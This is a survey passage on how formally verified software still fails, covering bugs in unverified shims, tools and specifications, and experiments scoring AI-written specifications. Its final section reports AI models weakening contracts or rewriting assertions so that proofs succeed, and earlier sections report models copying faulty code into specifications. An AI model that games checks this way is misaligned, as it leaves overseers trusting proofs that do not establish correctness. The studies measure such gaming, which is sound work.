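The records give much less support to the idea that residual failures come mainly from misunderstood requirements. Many of the CompCert faults were coding mistakes in the unverified front end or in the code that prints and expands instructions. A better specification would not have prevented them, so by the standard set earlier they support verifying or testing more of the code. Most of the other faults were false statements about the machine, such as the incomplete register lists and seL4's assumption about the cache. Barwise expected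 people to model computers well and users badly, and these faults are evidence against that. Barwise may still be right about users, because neither proof includes a model of them that could have failed.

The records may show few misunderstood needs partly because of how defects are counted, as with seL4's fixed timetable. CompCert's record can miss such cases too. Many programs depend on what GCC or another familiar compiler does, regardless of what the C standard says. If such a program misbehaves when CompCert compiles it correctly, CompCert's developers can fairly say that the program is at fault, and no defect is recorded.

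Both systems also started with unusual advantages. An international committee had been refining the C standard for years before CompCert existed, and thousands of compiler writers and programmers had argued over its details. seL4 belongs to a family of kernels that goes back to the 1990s, and one of its predecessors was already running in billions of devices. Experts in the field wrote the specifications, and the systems' users are programmers, who can read a manual and describe a problem precisely. A team specifying a hospital's booking system or a new payroll system has none of these advantages, so its specification is likely to contain more errors.

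## Searches for bugs in other verified systems

Most verified programs have had far fewer users than seL4 or CompCert, so researchers can learn more by looking for faults in them than by waiting for users to report them. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a search of three verified systems that took more than eight months. It found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had verified.

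### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages over a network. The three in the study, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, store copies of the same data on several servers so that the service keeps running when one crashes. A protocol, the set of rules that keeps the copies consistent, is hard to get right because messages can arrive late or out of order and a server can crash at any moment.

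IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single server. Chapar stores values under names and gives a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, which means roughly that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

The researchers read the code and specifications, and they ran the servers while a tool disturbed the network and disk in ways a real operating system allows. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. One of the four researchers, Xi Wang, had also helped build Verdi.

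Eleven of the bugs were in shims, three in verification tools and two in specifications. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

### A packet that arrives twice

Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, a simple protocol under which packets can be lost, reordered or duplicated. The published algorithm that Chapar implements assumes a reliable network. Each update lists the earlier updates it depends on, and a server applies an update only after applying those.

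Fonseca and colleagues broke the guarantee with three clients, A, B and C, each connected to a different server:

1. A stores "NA" under the name "key".
2. A replaces it with "Request".
3. B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name "key-effect".
4. C's server receives all three updates and applies them in order.
5. The network delivers a second copy of the packet from step 1. C's server checks whether it has applied everything this update depends on. It has, so it applies the update again, and "NA" overwrites "Request".
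6. C reads "Reply" under "key-effect", then reads "NA" under "key".

C can now see the reply but not the request that prompted it. The server's check rejects updates that arrive too early, but not old ones.

The same assumption about the network caused a second bug. Servers did not resend lost packets, so if a packet containing an update was lost, clients of the server it was sent to never saw that update and could also miss later ones that depended on it. Chapar's developers correctly answered that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties in their formal model. Among other repairs, they suggested replacing UDP, which would make the assumption true, and modelling reordered messages, which would remove part of the assumption from the proof.

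Several bugs in Verdi's shim were more ordinary. When the server saved a new snapshot of its data, it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. If a restarting server could not open its snapshot because of a temporary problem, such as too many open files, it continued as if no snapshot existed. Clients could then get answers that reflected nothing the server had done before the crash.

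One of the 11 shim bugs doesn't fit that label well. When a Verdi server falls behind, another server uses a function that calls itself once per entry to list the log entries the first server missed. If that server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the nested calls used up the stack, the memory reserved for unfinished function calls, and the program crashed. A tool had generated this function from verified Coq code. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use, and Fonseca and colleagues attribute the crash to the runtime underneath the shim.

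### Requests that take effect twice

A client that gets no answer sends its request again, because the network may have lost either the request or the reply. If the request was "add one to the counter" and the server carries out both copies, the counter goes up by two. IronFleet's server uses request numbers to detect repeats, so each request takes effect exactly once.

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to execute each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server to turn off its check for repeated requests, and the altered server still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a counter application supplied with IronFleet, and proved in Dafny that one operation could take the counter to any value.

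IronFleet's developers confirmed that the system did not guarantee that each request would take effect only once, but they did not accept that this was a bug. They said they had known about it and that an application could discard repeated requests itself. They also did not consider the guarantee part of linearizability, the formal property that makes a group of servers look like a single server. They added a comment to the source code explaining the limit. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect this guarantee.

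Whether this is a specification error therefore depends on the requirement, which the two groups read differently. The specification was certainly weak. The server was correct, so no user was affected, but a later programmer could have broken the check for repeats without any warning from the verifier.

The other specification bug was in an example client for Chapar. The client was supposed to check that anyone who sees a post about a photo can also see the photo, but it tested whether the post was empty when it should have tested the photo. Because the test ran only if the post contained the word "Uploaded", it could never fail.

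All three tool bugs concerned IronFleet. Its build program read only the first message in the verifier's output, so it missed a second message about the prover crashing. After such a crash, the build program accepted any program, including one that asserted "false". The second bug made the prover supplied with IronFleet crash, because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. With the third bug, a user who interrupted the verifier on Linux or macOS saw a report that it had found no errors. None of these bugs was in the core of the verifier, the part that reasons about proofs.

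### Testing what the proof leaves out

Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a toolkit called PK, which tests only the parts that a proof takes for granted.

PK tests the shim by replacing Verdi's verified code with small test programs. These check the properties that the verified code relies on: that messages between servers, and to and from clients, arrive intact, and that the log is intact after a restart. While they run, another tool duplicates and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short and returns spurious errors. PK tests the verification tools by giving them programs that should fail verification and checking that they do.

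To test a specification, PK disables random pieces of the program and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may be too weak. PK rediscovered IronFleet's missing guarantee this way, but it needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, for the three functions the researchers tried. A developer has to choose the functions, and without that choice to narrow it, the search could take a lot of computation.

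The PK toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, the useless check in the Chapar client and the interrupted verifier. The researchers built PK from these same 16 bugs, so the result doesn't show how often it would detect new ones. Running it on a fourth verified system would be a fairer test.

The study has other limits, most of them stated in the paper. The researchers concentrated on source code and specifications and excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so they may have undercounted bugs there. They could not know how many bugs they had missed. They also found only 16 bugs and studied only three systems, all research prototypes.

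Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, despite searching for them specifically. To judge how significant this was, they sampled a year of bug reports, from March 2015 to March 2016, for four unverified distributed systems in real use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, with at least one in each system, and 46 were in communication, recovery and the saving of logs and snapshots, which correspond roughly to the work of the shims. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, but the proportions are useful. At a ratio of 12 to 46, the 11 shim bugs found in the verified systems would come with about three protocol bugs. Since the expected number is so low, finding none is encouraging but not conclusive.

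The same sample shows that the protocol is a small part of a mature system. Only 2% of the bugs were in the protocol, while 230 were in the storage of data on individual machines and 160 were in management tools. Even a perfect proof of the protocol would not have prevented the storage and management bugs.

### Lost data in a verified file system

A file system should not lose data that a program has explicitly asked it to save, even if the computer then crashes. *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (2018) describes two tools that test this. ACE generates short sequences of file operations, and CrashMonkey simulates a crash after each sequence and checks what survives.

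The researchers ran 300 tests, each built around a single operation, on two verified file systems, FSCQ and Yxv6. FSCQ lost data even after a program had called fdatasync, the standard request to put a file's data safely on disk. The cause was an optimisation in the unverified code that connects FSCQ's Haskell code to C. The developers fixed the bug. The researchers reported no bug in Yxv6.

The researchers also found no new bugs in ext4 and XFS, two widely used, unverified Linux file systems, despite running about 254,000 additional tests on them. On this evidence, FSCQ was less reliable than two unverified competitors. The researchers found a total of ten new bugs in two other unverified file systems, btrfs and F2FS, but they also ran millions of longer tests on those systems that they did not run on FSCQ.

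### Errors in Amazon's specifications

Amazon's library aws-c-common provides basic data structures for other C programs, including some that handle encryption. Amazon's engineers had verified it with CBMC, a bounded model checker, which checks every possible execution but typically only for data up to a chosen size. The result is therefore weaker than a proof like seL4's.

For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting Amazon's 169 verification tasks to a second model checker, SeaHorn, and 153 of them to a third tool, KLEE. They describe six errors in the specifications and the code that supports them. At least three had been there for two years or more.

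One concerned a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product is too large to store. The specification was supposed to state that an error means the product is too large. The formula tested the sum instead. Correct code should have failed this check, since

2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴

is too large for 64 bits, while 2³² + 2³² = 2³³ fits easily. It passed because Amazon's engineers had limited the first number to two values, zero and the largest possible one, to save computing time. For those two values, the sum is always too large when the product is. SeaHorn was fast enough to do without the limit and immediately produced a counterexample.

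Amazon corrected the formula, but Priya and colleagues argue that the correction created another problem. When engineers compile the library for CBMC, CBMC's own overflow test replaces the library's multiplication code, so the corrected specification compares that test with itself.

In another case, a condition used "and" instead of "or" and could never be true, so the check behind it never ran. CBMC's coverage report showed the unused line, but apparently nobody noticed. Priya and colleagues found the error by using SeaHorn to look for checks that no execution can reach. A third error, in the definition of a valid buffer, led Amazon to review its CBMC proofs, and the reviewers found and fixed many related problems.

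Priya and colleagues say they found no new bugs in the library itself, though their appendix includes a library function with undefined behaviour. The function tests whether a region of memory contains only zeros, and the rules of C allow a compiler to translate it into code that gives the wrong answer. CBMC had never analysed the function, because the version of the library compiled for CBMC used a substitute. Nobody knows whether the fault has any effect in production.

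### What the WPA2 proofs left out

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to confirm each other's identity and agree on a fresh key for encrypting data. By 2017 researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret, and had separately proved the encryption secure. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) showed that the handshake and encryption were insecure when used together.

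The encryption combines the key with a packet number and protects the data only if a device never uses the same number twice with the same key. Installing a key resets the packet number to its starting value, so a device that installs the same key again will reuse packet numbers with that key.

Let K stand for "the key is secret", N for "no packet number repeats under one key" and D for "the data are secret". The handshake proof established K. The encryption proof established, in effect, that

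K and N ⇒ D

The security theorems for the WPA2 handshake and its encryption protocol are both true, but nobody had proved that a device never reuses a nonce with the same key. That depends on when and how often the device installs the key, and the models of the handshake did not include installation. The requirement that each device install each key only once could not be stated in those models, so no proof attempt could fail because it was missing. The standard did not rule out repeated installation, so correct implementations were vulnerable too.

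Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to reveal the weakness. The model includes the handshake, the encryption and several mechanisms that interact with them, and they used it to prove that the corrected protocol meets its security goals. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, which helps explain why earlier researchers had analysed it in pieces.

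These proofs all concern a protocol's design, not a program that implements it. WPA2 is therefore an example of how a formal model can omit something important, but it is not evidence of how often verified programs fail.

### Cryptographic libraries in 2026

A more recent search has led to a public dispute. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, which has verified parts of libcrux. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

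*We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's own firm, Symbolic Software, explains three of the four. (It refers to Cryspen as CE Labs.) One concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. At one step the program expands a compressed d-bit number x by calculating 3329x / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Programs usually do this by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, to 3329x before dividing and rounding down. The specification instead added 1664, which is the right constant for the reverse step, where the divisor is 3329. For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0, but the specification gives 832.

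The code was right and the specification was wrong, so a proof attempt should have exposed the mistake. According to Symbolic Software, it didn't because the project's build settings told the verifier to accept that part of the proof without checking it. The settings had a similar effect on a false lemma, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, chief research scientist at the developer, Cryspen, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, and that any change to the repository must pass verification again. Symbolic Software replied that no automated check ever turned on full verification for the slow modules, although the documentation marked the module containing the false lemma as fully verified. The dispute, in which both sides have a commercial interest, depends largely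 on what "verified" means. If the word applies only to code whose proofs a checker has accepted, the three errors do not refute Bhargavan, but the documentation was wrong to mark that module as fully verified.

By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reported a total of 16 vulnerabilities in six Cryspen projects. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both, but the projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented their limits and whether they routinely ran their proofs.

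Bhargavan also describes nine years of experience with HACL*, an older verified library whose code is in Firefox and Linux. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C code that accompanies the library, such as code that handles byte order on platforms the project did not test. The unverified code is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified source.

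### Where the errors were

The table counts the individual errors in these searches. It omits HACL*, for which Bhargavan gives no total.

| System | Specification or model | Unverified code | Tools or proofs | Code that broke a specification despite a checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCQ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aws-c-common | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
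| WPA2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 22 | 4 | 0 |

The eight errors listed for Verdi include the stack overflow, and the six for aws-c-common include a faulty stand-in for another function. The proportions in the bottom row mean little, because the researchers used different methods and stopped at different points. The zeros in the last column are more informative, and they agree with the random testing of CompCert, which found no wrong-code errors in the parts that its proof covered.

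"Specification errors" would be a misleading name for the whole collection. It fits the missing guarantee in IronFleet, the useless check in the Chapar client and most of Amazon's errors, where someone misstated what the program should do. But Fonseca and colleagues define a specification broadly enough to include assumptions about the network and the file system, which makes nearly every shim bug a specification problem too. A team that took this literally might look for the cause of a lost snapshot in its definition of linearizability instead of in the shim.

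"False environment assumptions" is a better label for the shim bugs, at least from the point of view of the proof. Verdi's proof assumed that the shim would store and return data correctly, and it didn't. If it had, the specification would have been adequate by the test based on E, S ⊢ R. To a programmer, though, the same 11 bugs are a mixture. Roughly four are plain coding mistakes, such as erasing the old snapshot too early. About four more come from misunderstanding the operating system or a library, for instance by expecting one network read to return a whole request. Only three, the duplicated packet, the lost packet and the exhausted stack, come from something the verified part itself assumed.

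For the plain mistakes, as for many of CompCert's, the most useful description is also the dullest: bugs in code that nobody had verified.

The WPA2 flaw was both a false assumption about the environment and a gap in the specification. The encryption proof assumed that packet numbers never repeat, but they could, because the designers had not specified when a device may install a key. The "environment" in this proof was another part of the same standard, so the designers could correct it, whereas nobody can correct the terrain of the Moon to fit a proof.

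### From prototypes to products

A research prototype probably has more shim bugs than a product would, because its builders want to show that they can verify a difficult protocol and may write the rest of the code quickly. All three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied had custom-built shims that had seen little use. A company running Chapar on a busy network would probably have encountered duplicated packets fairly soon and fixed the bug well before any paper reported it.

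Products also have shims, however, and after nine years of use, HACL* has likewise had more bugs in its unverified C code than in its specifications. In aws-c-common the pattern is reversed, with six errors in specifications and one in code. This is partly because Priya and colleagues set out to check Amazon's specifications, and because the library has no separate shim between a verified core and the network.

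Prototypes may also make specifications look better than they are. Experts had worked out linearizability and causal consistency long before anyone built these systems, as with the C standard behind CompCert. Prototypes also have few users who might complain that the specified behaviour is not what they need. The researchers did not ask users about this in any of the searches described here, so they were unlikely to find a mistaken requirement.

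## Experiments on specifications drafted by AI

People, mostly experts, wrote nearly all the specifications described so far. AI models now write specifications too, sometimes for code they wrote themselves. Researchers have tested these specifications mainly on programming-contest problems, and the scores depend heavily on the model and the information it is given. In one experiment, the best agent (a model that can run tools and revise its work) wrote specifications that passed every test for 78% of the problems. In another, three models that were given faulty code and no chance to reason step by step produced a good specification only about a quarter of the time.

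Researchers have to judge thousands of specifications to get such figures. They can't ask a user about each one, so they rely on substitutes, all of which miss some errors.

### Ways to score a specification

Researchers can test a specification on cases whose answers they know. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Verus-SpecGym* with a search task. A program receives a sorted list and a number k, and must return the first position at which k occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if k is not in the list. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the answer is 1. A good specification accepts 1 and rejects 3, even though 20 also occurs at position 3.

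The requirement R and the specification S can be treated as sets of input–output pairs. Agarwal and colleagues call the specification sound if it allows nothing the requirement forbids (S ⊆ R), and complete if it allows everything the requirement allows (R ⊆ S). They check the precondition and the postcondition separately for both properties, which gives four possible mistakes.

| Mistake | Name | Effect on a proof |
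|---|---|---|
| Requires each number to be larger than the one before | Incomplete precondition | Code that fails on repeated numbers can pass |
| Does not require the list to be sorted | Unsound precondition | A correct binary search fails |
| Does not allow the answer −1 | Incomplete postcondition | Correct code fails |
| Allows any position that holds k | Unsound postcondition | Code that returns a later position can pass |

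An unsound postcondition makes the specification too weak, while an unsound precondition makes it too strong, because the program then has to handle inputs that it will never receive. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms differently, with "soundness" for its check that a specification is not too strong and "completeness" for its check that it is not too weak.

A specification can score perfectly on outputs and still have a useless precondition. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Type-checking* with specifications they wrote themselves. The requirement was to return any integer y larger than a given integer x.

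| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| None | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Always false | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Every program meets the specification in the last row, yet a benchmark that tested only outputs would give it full marks.

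Tests cover a limited number of cases. To cover all of them, researchers can compare the specification with a reference that the model never saw. If P and Q are the model's precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ are those of the reference, the two specifications are equivalent when

P ⇔ P₀ and Q ⇔ Q₀

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to try to prove these implications. In one example, a function returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated postcondition required the result to have the minimum length, but not to come from the collection, so for the collection [1, 2] and [3] it allowed [9]. The reference ruled this out, so the comparison exposed the weakness.

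This method has two drawbacks. A failed proof does not show that the specifications differ. In one of Nair and colleagues' cases, a model specified that the result of an addition is x + y, while the reference required that the result minus x minus y be zero. The tool could not prove these equivalent. The reference can also be wrong. For the area of a triangle with base a and height h, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, correctly specified ah/2 for non-negative lengths. The reference had a misplaced condition and did not constrain the area of any triangle whose base was not zero, so it would have accepted an area of 999 for a = 2 and h = 3.

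Bad references may be fairly common. Wang, Jiang and colleagues screened 762 references and flagged 61 as suspicious, and reviewers marked 36 of these as probably faulty. When the researchers repaired one, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the repaired version.

They also applied several methods to the same 13,716 files, each containing a program, a generated specification and a proof. Tests rejected 23.6% of the files that Verus had accepted. Of the files that passed the tests, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. Overall, 42.3% of the accepted files passed the tests, the comparison and a check for trivial specifications. The share of good specifications is probably higher, because faulty references and failed proofs can exclude good ones, but acceptance by the verifier is still a poor measure of quality.

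A third way to test a specification is to alter the program, for instance by changing < to ≤, and see whether it still passes. Fonseca and colleagues did this with IronFleet. Ma and colleagues, who work with real bug fixes, also require the specification to reject the program as it was before the fix. But altering the program is a bad way to find specifications that copy faulty code exactly, because they will reject almost any change to that code, including the correction, and so appear strict.

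Finally, researchers can have an AI model judge whether a specification matches its requirement. In *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026), one model translates the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. Such judges are inexpensive and need no reference specification, but they miss errors that running the specification would reveal.

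### Specifications for faulty programs

Many experiments give the model code that already works and count a completed proof as a success, so they don't test whether the method can detect faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included faulty code as well.

The researchers collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. The programs averaged about 33 lines, and 500 were correct while 903 gave wrong answers. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini, both from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-v4-pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They switched off step-by-step reasoning in all three models.

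For each faulty program, a model received the requirement and the code but was not told that the code was wrong. It had to write a specification in ACSL, a language for specifying C programs, along with the loop invariants and other annotations a prover needs. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

A good specification should make this proof fail. Proofs also fail for other reasons, so the researchers ran each program on up to 40 contest tests, using a tool that stops a program when it violates its specification. Under their rule, a specification counted as correct only if it made the proof fail and accepted fewer than 60% of the runs that gave wrong answers. The rule is generous, and as published it does not check how many right answers the specification rejected.

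| Result for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong, and the proof failed | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled, and the proof succeeded | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak, and the proof succeeded | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Not valid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Between 24% and 26% of the faulty programs got a specification that was valid and matched the requirement. GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid ACSL than the other two models, but its share of correct specifications was hardly higher.

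That comparison is probably unfair to GPT-5.5. Its specifications often define auxiliary functions or axioms that the testing tool cannot run, and many of them were left unclassified. The researchers also labelled 50 specifications from each model by hand. Judging by the labels, half of each sample came from failed proofs. Among the 25 failures for GPT-5.5, people found 15 correct specifications and the automatic rule found seven. If 15 in 25 is typical of its 694 failed proofs, GPT-5.5 wrote about 416 correct specifications, which is 46% of the total instead of 26%. The same calculation barely changes the figures for the other two models. Twenty-five cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they cast doubt on the finding that the strongest model was no more faithful than the others.

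### When the wrong program passes

In 2,709 attempts, the three models produced 185 specifications that let a faulty program pass, a rate of 7% overall and 4% for GPT-5.5. With the same information, the models got only 277 proofs for correct programs, so 40% of all the successful proofs were for faulty programs. For GPT-5.5, the share was 21%.

These percentages depend on the mix of programs. If half the programs were faulty, about 13% of GPT-5.5's successful proofs would be for faulty programs. The share would be lower for a team whose code is usually correct, but that team would also have less need for proofs.

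The totals hide a large difference between simple and complicated programs. The next table combines the three models.

| Program structure | Correct programs proved | Faulty programs proved |
|---|---|---|
| No branches or loops | 60% | 28% |
| Branches only | 54% | 18% |
| Single loops | 13% | 4% |
| Nested loops | 1% | 0.5% |

Almost no programs with nested loops passed verification, whether correct or faulty, because the annotations were too poor or the automatic provers too limited for proofs to succeed. The low rate of false passes among complicated programs therefore doesn't show that the specifications were good. Among programs without loops, where proofs were feasible, about 22% of the faulty ones passed.

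The automatic rule classified 111 of the 185 specifications behind these false passes as misled and 74 as weak. For GPT-5.5, the numbers were 27 and 6. The rule is questionable here because a program that provably meets its specification should not violate it during a test, unless the input breaks the precondition or the specification contains a false axiom. A specification that copied the faulty code perfectly would accept every wrong answer, and the published rule would classify it as weak.

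The labels that people assigned are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. Among the 75 passing specifications in the samples, people judged 48 misled and 27 weak. For GPT-5.5, they judged 19 misled and six weak. Copying was a more common reason for a false pass in this experiment than weakness, although discussions of AI-written proofs have focused mostly on weak specifications.

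### Why showing only the code gives more proofs

The researchers also compared what the models did with different information about the 500 correct programs. Across the three models, they got these results:

| What the model saw | Specifications proved, of 1,500 |
|---|---|
| Code only | 341 (23%) |
| Requirement and code | 277 (18%) |
| Requirement and the function's inputs and outputs | 139 (9%) |

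It seems strange that telling a model what the program is for should make it less successful. One of the contest problems shows how this happens. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell. To get the rhombus of order n, one takes the rhombus of order n − 1 and adds every cell that shares a side with it. The program must return the number of cells, and the code simply calculates

2n(n − 1) + 1

Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition stating that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1. The code computes the same formula, so the verifier only had to prove that the formula equals itself, which it did immediately.

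When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it described how the rhombus grows. With c(n) for the number of cells, it wrote

c(1) = 1 and c(n) = c(n − 1) + 4(n − 1)

and required the result to equal c(n). This is a much better specification, because it states the growth rule from the problem and leaves the program's formula to be checked. Proving that the two agree takes a short induction. If the formula holds for n − 1, then

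c(n) = 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1) + 1

Frama-C's automatic provers do not do induction unaided, so the proof failed and the better specification counted as a failure.

Suppose the programmer had typed 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake, which gives five cells for order 1. A model that works from the code would very likely copy that formula into the specification, and the proof would succeed just as quickly. A specification based on the growth rule would have exposed the mistake. A benchmark that counts proofs for correct programs therefore rewards copying from the code, which produces wrong specifications when the program is faulty. De Millo and colleagues' demand that program and specification be "independently derived" applies to this case.

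Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to give the requirement more weight with a method called RULER. The model first derives the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone, then is given the code and writes the full specification. It revises the specification for up to three rounds, using the verifier's messages and an AI judge's verdict. The judge can accept a specification even if the proof has failed, since the proof should fail when the program is faulty.

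Separating the two stages did little by itself. Successes on faulty programs went from 676 to 680 of 2,709, and on correct programs they fell from 277 to 248 of 1,500. With revision, the totals rose to 799 on faulty programs and 364 on correct ones. GPT-5.5 was an exception on faulty programs, where its successes fell from 256 to 251 with revision. Its share of correct specifications peaked after one round and then fell. The researchers suspect that later rounds can bring a specification closer to the faulty code. This is plausible, because a verifier's message shows that code and specification don't match but not which one is wrong.

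They also compared the specifications with HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons about the code in ordinary language and predicts whether it is correct. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt accepted 88% of the correct programs and 6% of the faulty ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and faulty programs, was 0.91. The published figure for GPT-5.5's specifications is 0.26, but it counts a faulty program as accepted whenever its specification was not classed as correct, even if the proof failed. Counting only programs that the verifier accepted gives about 0.61, which is still poor, mainly because three-quarters of the correct programs got no proof.

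### Agents that see only the problem

Verus-SpecGym, published in May 2026, tests whether an agent can write the precondition and postcondition for a contest problem stated in ordinary language. The agent doesn't have to prove anything, and it sees no solution to the problem. This makes the task easier in one respect, because an agent with no faulty code to copy cannot write a misled specification.

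The 581 tasks all come from the contest site Codeforces. Each agent had 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 per problem. It could run Verus, read its documentation, study a worked example and revise its specification after trying it on three sample cases. All three were cases the specification should accept, so the agent got no examples of invalid inputs or wrong outputs.

The hidden tests are unusually demanding because many come from "hacks", which are inputs that Codeforces contestants submit to try to break a rival's program. The site checks whether the input is valid and whether the rival's answer is right. Each hack provides either an invalid input that a precondition should reject or a valid input with an answer that a contestant's program gave. On average, a task has 21 invalid inputs and about 80 valid ones, along with 55 wrong answers and about 78 right ones.

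Verus specifications can contain statements such as "for every position in the list", which a computer cannot run like ordinary code. For each test case, the researchers first tried to prove with Verus that the specification accepted or rejected it. If they could prove neither, they translated the specification into executable Rust and ran it. A specification counted as a success only if it got every test case right.

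| Model | Passed all tests | Passed the tests for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The last three models have publicly available weights. Many of their specifications failed because they were not valid Verus code or used features that the researchers' tool could not run, so their low scores only partly reflect how well they understood the problem. The fixed budget may also have affected the ranking, since $2.50 buys less work from a more expensive model.

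The right-hand column shows results from tests without invalid inputs and wrong answers. GPT-5.3-Codex's score drops by 19 percentage points when the researchers include them. Nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted everything they should but also let through an invalid input or a wrong answer.

Some mistakes were about inputs, such as leaving out a guarantee stated in the problem. Others were about outputs. One specification accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor where the problem asked for pairs without one, and another accepted rectangles that were not the best available. For a problem about overlapping intervals, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated postcondition that rejected valid answers. Claude Opus 4.6 specified the same problem correctly with a simpler description.

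Models often fail to specify problems that they can solve. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems that had a single right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. When asked to write an ordinary Python program instead, the same model solved 153 of them (82%). In those cases the program would have been more trustworthy than the specification, and a failed proof might lead a team to change code that was already right.

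The researchers also used GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications. It approved 49 (26%) of 191 that were valid but wrong. Catching the other three-quarters without any test cases is a fairly favourable result for an AI judge. But the model was reviewing its own work and may have misread the problem the same way both times, so a different model might have done better. The comparison covers only errors that the tests caught, so it can't show whether the judge caught any that the tests missed.

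### Changing what has to be proved

A model that can edit the whole file can also get a proof by changing the statement it was asked to prove. Two studies of older or weaker models measured how often models do this.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to complete the verification of 303 C functions. VeriFast verifies programs that use memory in complicated ways and needs many annotations. Only 31.4% of the 2,727 results passed. Most of the errors came from unfamiliarity with VeriFast, so the pass rate measures proof writing more than understanding of requirements.

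The researchers gave the model each contract (the preconditions and postconditions) in three versions, one in ordinary language and two in VeriFast's notation, and then checked whether the model's version still meant the same thing. It was weaker in 116 cases. Of these, 114 began with ordinary language, which is 13% of the ordinary-language cases, and the other two began with VeriFast's notation. The checkers often disagreed about the ordinary-language versions because the descriptions were ambiguous, so some of the 114 may be defensible readings.

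Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models on 630 C programs in *LiveFMBench*. Each program contained an assertion, a statement that must be true at a certain point, and the model had to add whatever the verifier needed to prove it. Some models altered the program or the assertion. When Xu and colleagues stopped counting these cases as successes, the success rate fell by about a fifth on average.

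In one case, the original assertion stated that every element of an array is zero. The model replaced zero with an expression that gives 1 if the element's position, divided by 65,536 and rounded down, exceeds 250, and 0 otherwise. It had probably taken this expression from the code that fills the array. The array has fewer than 100,000 elements, so the expression is always zero and the change is harmless. But this is the same problem as with the rhombus formula. The model changed the assertion to match the code because it could not prove that the code satisfied the original.

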